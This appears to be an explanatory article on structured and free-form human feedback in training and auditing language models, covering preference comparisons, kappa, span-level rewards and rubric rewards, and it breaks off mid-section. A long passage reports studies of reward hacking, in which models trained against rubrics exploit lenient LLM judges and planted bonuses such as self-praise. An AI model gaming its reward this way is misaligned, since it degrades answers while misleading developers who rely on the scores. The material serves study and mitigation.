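# Structured human feedback and free-form annotation in the training and audit of AI systems

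## What a feedback record contains and how training and audit use it

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of what a system produces. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody has written down a formula for a good answer. People can still usually tell a good answer from a bad one, and they find this easier than writing a good one themselves. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a core reason the approach works.

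People can also read stored judgments to investigate why a model behaves as it does, or whether its developer trained it as it claims. How much they learn depends on how the annotators (the people developers pay or ask to judge outputs) expressed their opinions, and on what the developer kept with each judgment. A feedback record is one stored judgment together with whatever identifies the output, the annotator, the instructions and the time.

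### One answer, judged five ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot advises cooling the rice within an hour, storing it in a sealed container, eating it within ten days and reheating it until it steams. Most of this advice is sound, but ten days is much too long.

A thumbs-down takes an annotator about a second and records only one bit of information, that they disliked the answer. It doesn't record whether they objected to the ten days, the tone or the length. Chat products collect these votes from users during ordinary use, and Lambert mentions a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), that can learn from them without a second answer to compare.

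In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose the rival answer gives three days but omits the advice on cooling, and the annotator prefers it. The record shows which answer the annotator preferred, but not by how much or whether it meets any absolute standard. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen; both may be wrong. Some forms also ask how strong the preference is. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the ratings to a choice between A and B before training on them.

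A rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, often with weights, gives the reader a better idea of why an annotator judged a response as they did. If the annotator gives 1 out of 5 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 4 for completeness, the problem is evidently with the facts. But the scores do not show which fact is wrong, and the rubric has no place to record a fault that its author did not anticipate. Scores are also hard to compare between annotators. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, notes that annotators use rating scales inconsistently and tend to drift towards the middle.

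A span is a marked passage in the output to which a judgment applies. Here the annotator highlights "ten days" and picks "factual error" from a menu, so the record shows the exact location and type of fault. It includes the correct figure only if the form has a field for one. Omissions are also hard to mark with spans. If the answer had left out the reheating advice, the annotator would have had no words to highlight.

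Finally, the annotator could write two sentences: "Ten days is far too long for cooked rice and could make someone ill. Keep the advice about cooling it quickly." This comment contains the fault, its consequence and the part worth keeping, which is more than any of the other forms holds. But it provides no number to average, and a second annotator might write about something else. The comment also doesn't mention clarity, which could mean that the answer was clear or that the annotator never considered it. The survey calls this descriptive feedback and distinguishes it from prescriptive feedback, in which the annotator edits or rewrites the answer and so gives the model a finished text to imitate.

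A thumbs-down, a comparison, a rubric score and a marked span are structured feedback, because the annotator fills in predefined fields. A written comment is free-form feedback. Many feedback forms combine the two by asking for a rationale, a short written reason for a structured judgment.

### Structure and linkage

The structure of a feedback record and its linkage vary independently, so a tidy form does not guarantee a traceable record. Structure is how the annotator expresses the judgment. Linkage is whether anyone can later trace the stored judgment to the exact output, the annotator, the version of the instructions and the training run that used it.

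| | Linked | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | A comparison stored with both rice answers, the annotator's code, the instruction version and the training run | A spreadsheet column of accuracy scores whose answers somebody has since deleted |
| **Free-form** | The two-sentence comment, filed under the answer's identifier with the same details | A message in a team chat: "the cooking answers have got worse since last week" |

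Feedback records also differ in what they link a judgment to. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset with scores on several predefined qualities, ties its scores to particular answers but has no annotator identifiers, whereas another dataset, MultiPref, includes them. The paper's method requires data showing which votes came from the same person, because it keeps a small table for each annotator. The table estimates how often that person picks A, picks B or calls a tie when A is really the better answer, and likewise for the other cases. The method estimates the true preferences from the current tables, recomputes the tables from those estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle. Comparisons on which the more reliable annotators agree then count for more in training.

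A full linked record for the rice answer might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output identifier | Prompt 48213, answers A and B, with the full text of all three |
| Model version | Assistant 3, checkpoint of 2 March 2026 |
| Annotator pseudonym | R-117 |
| Instruction version | 2.4 (truthfulness comes before helpfulness) |
| Judgment | B preferred to A; accuracy of A, 1 out of 5; span "ten days" marked as factual error |
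| Rationale | "Ten days is far too long for cooked rice and could make someone ill." |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:32; 95 seconds spent |
| Later training use | Reward-model run 12, training portion; left out of run 13 |

The instruction version is probably the field that people most underrate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful annotator could therefore have followed the instructions correctly at both stages and given opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers.

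The fields also changed. Annotators at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. OpenAI replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. As a result, not every prompt has an entry in every field, and a later reader needs the version history to tell whether an annotator skipped a question or never saw it.

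The last field, later training use, also keeps readers from assuming that a record shaped the model just because it exists. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased preference data probably never reaches a final model. A record's provenance consists of its origin and the account of its later processing.

### From judgments to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human judgments. InstructGPT is the historical template. Developers have since changed many of its parts, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes the same core steps in the same order: people rank outputs, a reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores the reward model gives its outputs.

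OpenAI began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts. This produced a passable assistant whose outputs people could then judge.

Annotators next compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine outputs per prompt. They gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this method produced many comparisons with little effort. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

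In the last stage, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model, rather than a human, scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the assistant's word choices moved away from those of the earlier, imitation-trained version. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

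The reward model's training left out much of what the annotators entered. The objective used the pairs but not the 1-to-7 marks or the yes-or-no answers. The interface encouraged annotators to declare a tie when two outputs seemed equally good, but the training procedure dropped the ties.

The step from a choice to a number rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

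$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the same thing in the notation that most papers now use, as the sigmoid function of the difference in scores. Equal scores mean a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the closer the probability comes to certainty. To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

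$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

averaged over all the pairs. Let A be the rice answer with ten days and B the one with three, and suppose that a half-trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1+exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The annotator in fact chose B, to which the model gave only 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Had the annotator chosen A, the loss would have been 0.31. Training lowers the loss by moving A's score down and B's score up.

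Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1 and the loss at 1.31. *Poolwise* (2026) proves more generally that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking within that prompt. Training on pairs therefore determines how answers to one prompt compare with each other, but not the level of the scores for that prompt. Scores of 1.2 for a rice answer and 0.8 for a poem do not show that the rice answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own examples averaged zero. Training on absolute ratings does constrain the level for each prompt, because the loss grows whenever the model's average for a prompt moves away from the annotators' average.

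Training on the preference alone discards the annotator's reasons. The annotator preferred B because of the ten days, but B was also shorter, so a reward model that had only learned to favor brevity would fit this pair equally well. Other pairs may or may not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the model outputs a single score, which doesn't show which explanation is correct for that model.

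Disagreement among annotators also tends to disappear. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly use the majority label, and Huang and colleagues object that a three-to-two vote then has the same effect on training as a unanimous one. If the model trains on all five votes of a three-to-two split, its best prediction is 60% for the winner, which the formula translates to a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. If it trains only on the majority label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

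*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used variant that trains the language model directly on the preferences, without reinforcement learning. This variant still learns from chosen and rejected answers, which don't record the reasons for the choice.

A written comment can't be used directly in this arithmetic, so a developer who wants to train on one must first convert it into another form. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes one method, in which a language model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers. A scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the prompt and that revision. The final training pair doesn't include the comment, so only a linked record would show that the new advice to eat the rice within three days came from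 a comment annotator R-117 wrote in March.

### Two things an auditor might examine

The word "audit" is used broadly in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from three related terms. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims so that others can rely on the conclusions. The paper proposes audits of whole companies, with access to non-public material that includes training processes and governance records.

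An audit of training feedback uses existing records to trace a model back to the human judgments behind it. In the rice case, the auditor would check whether annotators saw answers with dangerous storage times, what instructions they were following, whether they rejected those answers, and whether the rejections were used in training. A review of a finished system doesn't need that history. The reviewer asks the chatbot two hundred questions about food storage and has people judge the replies, which creates new feedback records about the current system.

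A review of the chatbot and an audit of its training records can lead to different conclusions. The review may show that the chatbot gives bad advice on rice without showing why. The audit may find no errors in the records even though the model still gives the bad advice, perhaps because the reward model learned to give short answers higher scores. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally against judging a whole system by one component in isolation.

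Outsiders can currently do much more reviewing than auditing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of his book, Lambert observes that industrial RLHF is too closed for outsiders to check whether a model's behaviour matches the specification given to its annotators. He adds in the current version that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The law may require developers to keep some records, but very little of what they keep is public.

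### Agreement is not accuracy

Whoever uses feedback records, for training or for audit, has to decide how far to trust them, and the usual place to start is reliability: whether different annotators, or the same annotator on different days, give the same judgment. The raw percentage of agreement flatters the annotators, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

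$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two annotators each sort the same 100 answers into 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable, and agree on 80 of them. Chance alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 for "acceptable" plus the same for "unacceptable", or 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

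The same 80% agreement can mean much less when harmful answers are rare. If each annotator calls 90 of the 100 answers harmless, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The two annotators never agree that an answer is harmful, so all 80 of their agreements are on answers they both called harmless.

A judgment is valid if it tracks the quality it is meant to measure, and even a perfect kappa does not show that judgments are valid. Two annotators who both mistakenly believe that rice keeps for ten days will agree with each other every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which one annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Each may be entirely consistent from week to week, and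 so pass any test of repeatability, while measuring something other than what the developer intended. To catch this, the paper suggests, among other things, examining how annotators interpret the criteria.

Inconsistency is also worth measuring because it does not always average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

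What counts as valid feedback depends on why the developer collected it. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have a say because they represent the public. OpenAI's contractors on InstructGPT mostly stood in for the designers, so OpenAI screened applicants on how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers. On a factual question, agreement among annotators is some evidence that they have found the answer. But Coyne argues that when annotators represent a divided public, low agreement may accurately reflect that division, and a developer who selects for high agreement will remove the disagreement they set out to measure.

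A feedback record must provide comparable numbers for training and reasons for later readers. People who design feedback collection disagree about how to do both. Some favor structured judgments, which training can use directly and anyone can count and compare. Others favor free-form comments, which preserve the annotator's reasons and leave room for faults that a form's designers did not foresee. Still others favor letting annotators comment first and then converting the comments into structured records, each linked to the words it came from.

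## The case for structured judgments

Suppose a developer has 10,000 feedback records on answers about food storage, each with a yes-or-no field for "gives a safe time limit". The developer can count the failures, compare model versions, and calculate how often two annotators agreed. A training program can use the field directly. If the feedback were written comments instead, someone would first have to work out which ones concern time limits and what each annotator thought about them.

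Supporters of explicit criteria also value the control they offer. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) argue that such criteria let a developer see why an answer scored badly, choose which qualities to reward, and revise the criteria as the model changes, none of which a single overall score allows. They acknowledge that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

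Fixed fields also make annotators answer the same question. If the time-limit field is compulsory, every annotator has to judge the time limit. Kappa requires this, because it measures agreement between people who sorted the same items using the same set of categories.

### From a single choice to separate ratings

Pairwise comparison is the loosest structured form, since annotators decide for themselves what "better" means. Attribute ratings split that judgment into named qualities. In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict the five ratings separately, and the developer can decide afterwards how much weight to give each. Because verbosity has its own scale, the data separate an answer's brevity from its correctness. But annotators have to use the same five attributes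 for every prompt, whatever its subject.

### Rewards for marked passages

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on the location of errors as well as their type. In the main task, a model answered factual questions in a short paragraph, using encyclopedia passages supplied with each question. Fifteen annotators, chosen through a qualification test, marked three types of error in the answers: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support; and missing information.

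Two annotators independently marked the same 300 answers, and they rarely highlighted exactly the same words. In the rice answer, one person might highlight "ten days" and another the whole clause about eating the rice within ten days. The researchers therefore used larger units, counting relevance errors by sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons), factual errors by sentence, and missing information by whole answer. The annotators agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, 92% of sentences and 85% of completeness judgments.

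These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement. Annotators judged about three quarters of the answers incomplete, so two people guessing "incomplete" at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% agreement on completeness therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

The team trained a separate reward model for each error type. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and the factual model does the same for sentences. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number, which it learned from pairs of answers. The language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward for token $t$ is

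$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The term $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied as soon as its segment is complete. The final term penalizes drift from the starting model by comparing the probabilities that the current and initial models give to token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

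The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly claims that it takes longer, and its second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false claim, a total of −0.2. The second gets +0.8, and a further +0.3 for completeness is added at the end. A conventional reward model would give the whole answer a single score, −0.35 in the illustration, and the training algorithm would have to infer which sentence caused it.

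To test the method, the team had the same annotators compare pairs of answers and trained a second model on those preferences. People then judged both models' answers to 200 new questions. They rated the span-trained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and it made fewer errors of fact and relevance. The preference-trained model made more relevance errors than the model both started from.

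Overall, annotators preferred the span-trained model's answer on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the rival model's on 49 (24.5%), and the rest were ties. That margin could easily be due to chance. The 39 to 19 result on completeness is less likely to be.

Removing one reward model at a time showed what each contributed. Without the relevance model, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179 because the language model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual model, the language model answered more directly but invented more. Developers can also adjust the answers by changing the weight given to each reward model. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 produced longer answers that were more complete and factual but less relevant.

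Wu and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to learn from than broad ones. Their completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of narrow questions, because a program built the completeness pairs by checking which facts each answer shared with an annotator's corrected version, and labels from one mechanical rule are easier to predict than people's overall preferences.

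A practical drawback of the method is that someone must define suitable error types for each new task. The paper's closing questions included whether a language model such as GPT-4 could supply the detailed feedback instead of people. Much of the later work on structured rewards has used language models for this. Process reward models also judge an answer piece by piece, by scoring the individual steps of a solution. The larger body of work that Shan and Shao survey uses written criteria to judge the whole answer, often with a new list for each prompt.

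### How a rubric becomes a reward

A developer who trains on a rubric needs three things for each prompt: the criteria, their weights, and a judge to decide which criteria an answer meets. The judge is usually an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a person. In the common version, it gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

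$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the judge's 1 or 0. The table applies four invented criteria to the two rice answers, assuming that B includes the reheating advice.

| Criterion | Weight | A (ten days) | B (three days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a limit of four days or less | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Includes advice to cool the rice quickly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
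| Includes advice to reheat until steaming | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses clear language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **6/10 = 0.6** | **7/10 = 0.7** |

B wins, as it did with the human annotator, and anyone can see why. The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the author had given the time limit a weight of 2, A would have scored 6/8 (0.75) and B 5/8 (about 0.63), and training would have favored the dangerous answer.

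Many rubric experiments then use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers, often 16, to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With only A and B in the group, the average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so A gets −1 and B gets +1.

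Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this approach to medicine and science, where few questions have an answer that a program can check. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* page gives the main medical result, on a 1,000-question version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. A model trained on a judge's simple overall ratings of its answers scored 0.2489. The best version trained with rubrics scored 0.3194, a relative gain of 28%. In that version, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall score instead of using the weighted sum.

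HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so a model trained to meet lists of criteria may have an advantage on it, even when the lists differ. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence from tests in other formats. Its researchers derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with a judge that could see supporting material hidden from the model. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics it had not seen. It also beat the untrained version on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

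Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues make the case for checklists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). Their method draws up a checklist for each instruction, combines the results in a weighted sum, and uses the scores to pick preferred and rejected answers for Direct Preference Optimization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, also reports that a checklist judge trained better language models than specialized reward models did, even though it was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently not a reliable guide to how well it will train a model.

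### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, researchers defined the error types and people marked the errors. In most of the rubric work, models both write the criteria and apply them. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model the question and a reference answer, and prompted it to write criteria in four categories: "Essential" (critical facts and safety checks), "Important" (key reasoning), "Optional" (style and extra depth), and "Pitfall" (common mistakes). The model also set each criterion's weight. Another model then applied the rubric to each training answer.

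An expert's knowledge can reach such a rubric mainly through the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for models trained on rubrics written with them. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use existing preferences instead. A model sees a preferred and a rejected answer and writes criteria that distinguish them. The human contribution, if there is one, is the original choice between the two answers.

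A model-written rubric still makes the developer's standard explicit, and anyone with access can check each verdict against the text. But the verdicts and weights may contain no human judgment. To learn what people thought of the answers, an auditor would have to look at the reference answers or preferences behind the rubric, if the developer kept them.

### Training to the list

The chief objection to rubric rewards is that a model can learn to satisfy the listed criteria while its answers get worse. A third rice answer, C, might give a three-day limit, include the advice on cooling and reheating, and use clear language, but also contain four paragraphs of padding and a claim that thorough reheating makes rice safe however long it has stood on the counter. The claim is false because some bacteria that grow in rice leave a toxin that survives reheating. C still meets all four criteria and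 scores 1.0. In a group with A and B, the average reward is about 0.77, so C is the only answer that training makes more likely.

Scale AI, the data company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, has also produced some of the best evidence for this objection. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), including Gunjal, trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using model-written rubrics and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but training never used the panel's scores.

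The weak judge's mistakes were mostly false acceptances. On science questions, it wrongly ticked 19.8% of criteria and wrongly left 4.4% unticked. The researchers also measured what share of the criteria it newly credited at each stage of training the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

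Some false credits went to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In other cases the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a passage on the right general topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but in about the same proportions.

The rubrics were also incomplete, so better judging solved only part of the problem. The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

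Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. They had a model classify nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76.1%, on presence, which is another reason not to treat a higher HealthBench score as proof of better answers overall.

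The evidence has limits. Every judge in the study was a model, although the panel's verdicts agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and they describe the link between presence-heavy rubrics and falling quality as a correlation.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a fault in the training reward to test cause and effect. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model found and exploited the bonus, at points between steps 68 and 478 of training. The researchers think the feature was too rare in the other two settings for the model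 to discover it in time.

Rewarding self-praise could severely damage a model's performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a planted fault scored 47.4, but the model rewarded for self-praise scored only 36.1. A general test based on pairwise comparisons by an LLM judge sometimes failed to detect the problem. On that test, a model trained to follow instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. The experiment shows that models exploit a judge's biases when they find them, but real biases may be weaker or harder to find than the planted bonus of 0.5.

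### Better rubrics, better judges and rubric dropout

Defenders of rubrics can reply that the remedy for a bad rubric is a better one. Suppose the rice rubric gains a criterion with a weight of −5 for claiming that reheating makes old rice safe. In the version of the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of the negative weight, here 5 points. The total is now 15, so B scores 12/15 (0.80), A scores 11/15 (0.73), and C drops to last place with 10/15 (0.67). This correction depends on someone foreseeing the mistake.

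Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, try to reduce the need to anticipate criteria by drawing new ones from pairwise comparisons during training. If the model starts producing answers like C, comparing one with an earlier answer may expose the false claim, which can then become the basis for a new criterion.

Developers can also pay for a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality roughly in half in medicine and by more in science. But even in science, the best case, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the panel judged without a rubric.

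Another option is to stop training in time, and the same paper offers a way to do this without an expensive panel. The model is given the rubric and writes ten answers to a prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

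Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as written but use only part of it at each training step. A program removes a random share of the criteria, always leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. Every answer in the group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The method is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to look well organized, from earning a reward every time.

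The rice rubric has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. Under the full rubric, B leads A by one point before the division. If the time limit is dropped, A leads by three. If the cooling advice is dropped, B leads by four, and if either of the other two criteria is dropped, B still leads by one. B's average lead is (−3 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75, which is three quarters of the original lead because a quarter of the criteria are removed. Training therefore still favors B on average, but it pushes towards A, the ten-day answer, on steps where the time limit is dropped. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavy criterion, and the paper's tentative explanation is that the noise slows the learning of tricks more than general improvement.

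The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, about 30% dropped | Late, about 50% dropped |
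|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the late score in all but one of the twelve comparisons, by up to seven points, and reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. It barely changed the peak score. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than dropout's late score. So dropout slows the decline without preventing it, and is most useful to developers who can't tell when the peak has passed.

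Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another is removed. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50%. Yang and colleagues found that this further improved results in both subjects at every model size. Dropping about 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than it was without dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

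They also tested a rival method from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives more training weight to the criteria from which the current model can learn most. Its late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. This may be because the extra weight goes to the criteria that the model is learning to game. All these results come from one training run per condition, and no person graded the answers.

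### When the rubric prefers the machine

In September 2026, Meta's researchers found a related problem in how LLMs judge expert writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes their test, in which they removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. LLM judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task in the standard way, the replacement scored higher every time.

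Meta's explanation resembles the one for the medical rubrics. Under the criteria, breadth and fluent prose earned credit, and human authors lost points for deliberate omissions. An expert may omit a topic because it doesn't belong in an introduction. If the rubric lists that topic, the expert loses points, so a writer trained against such a rubric would learn to include everything.

Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections outscored the model's. In a preliminary test with 52 sections, seven rounds of revision moved the average gap on held-out papers from 4.2 points in the model's favor to 2.76 points in the experts' favor. The team then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, against the new rubrics. On the harshest of three, it reached 9.60 on a scale where human writing scores 10.

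A rubric adjusted until experts win is not independent evidence that experts write better, or that a model scoring well on it writes as well as they do. The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgments comparing the trained model with the same model before training. The researchers, judging sections of their own papers, favored the trained model by 16 to 2, and the judgments on short stories favored it by 19 to 1. Neither comparison tested whether the model wrote as well as an expert. On Wikipedia articles, even Meta's own rubric gave the trained model only 4.0 out of 10, up from 2.7 before training.

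## The case for free-form comments

Language models can now read written comments, so supporters of free-form feedback see no need to reduce the comments to a number before training.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) describes what a developer loses by turning written comments into numerical scores. A reviewer might call one answer redundant but correct, and another compact but full of typos, and both comments could receive a score of 0.8. Many real comments are also mixed, emotional or unsure, so any number a developer gives them is somewhat arbitrary. Because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task, the same score can also mean different things in different subjects.

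### What a comment adds, and who can use it

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. If a developer could already predict with 73% confidence which rice answer the annotator would choose, learning the choice provides on average

$$-0.73\log_2 0.73 - 0.27\log_2 0.27 \approx 0.84 \text{ bits}$$

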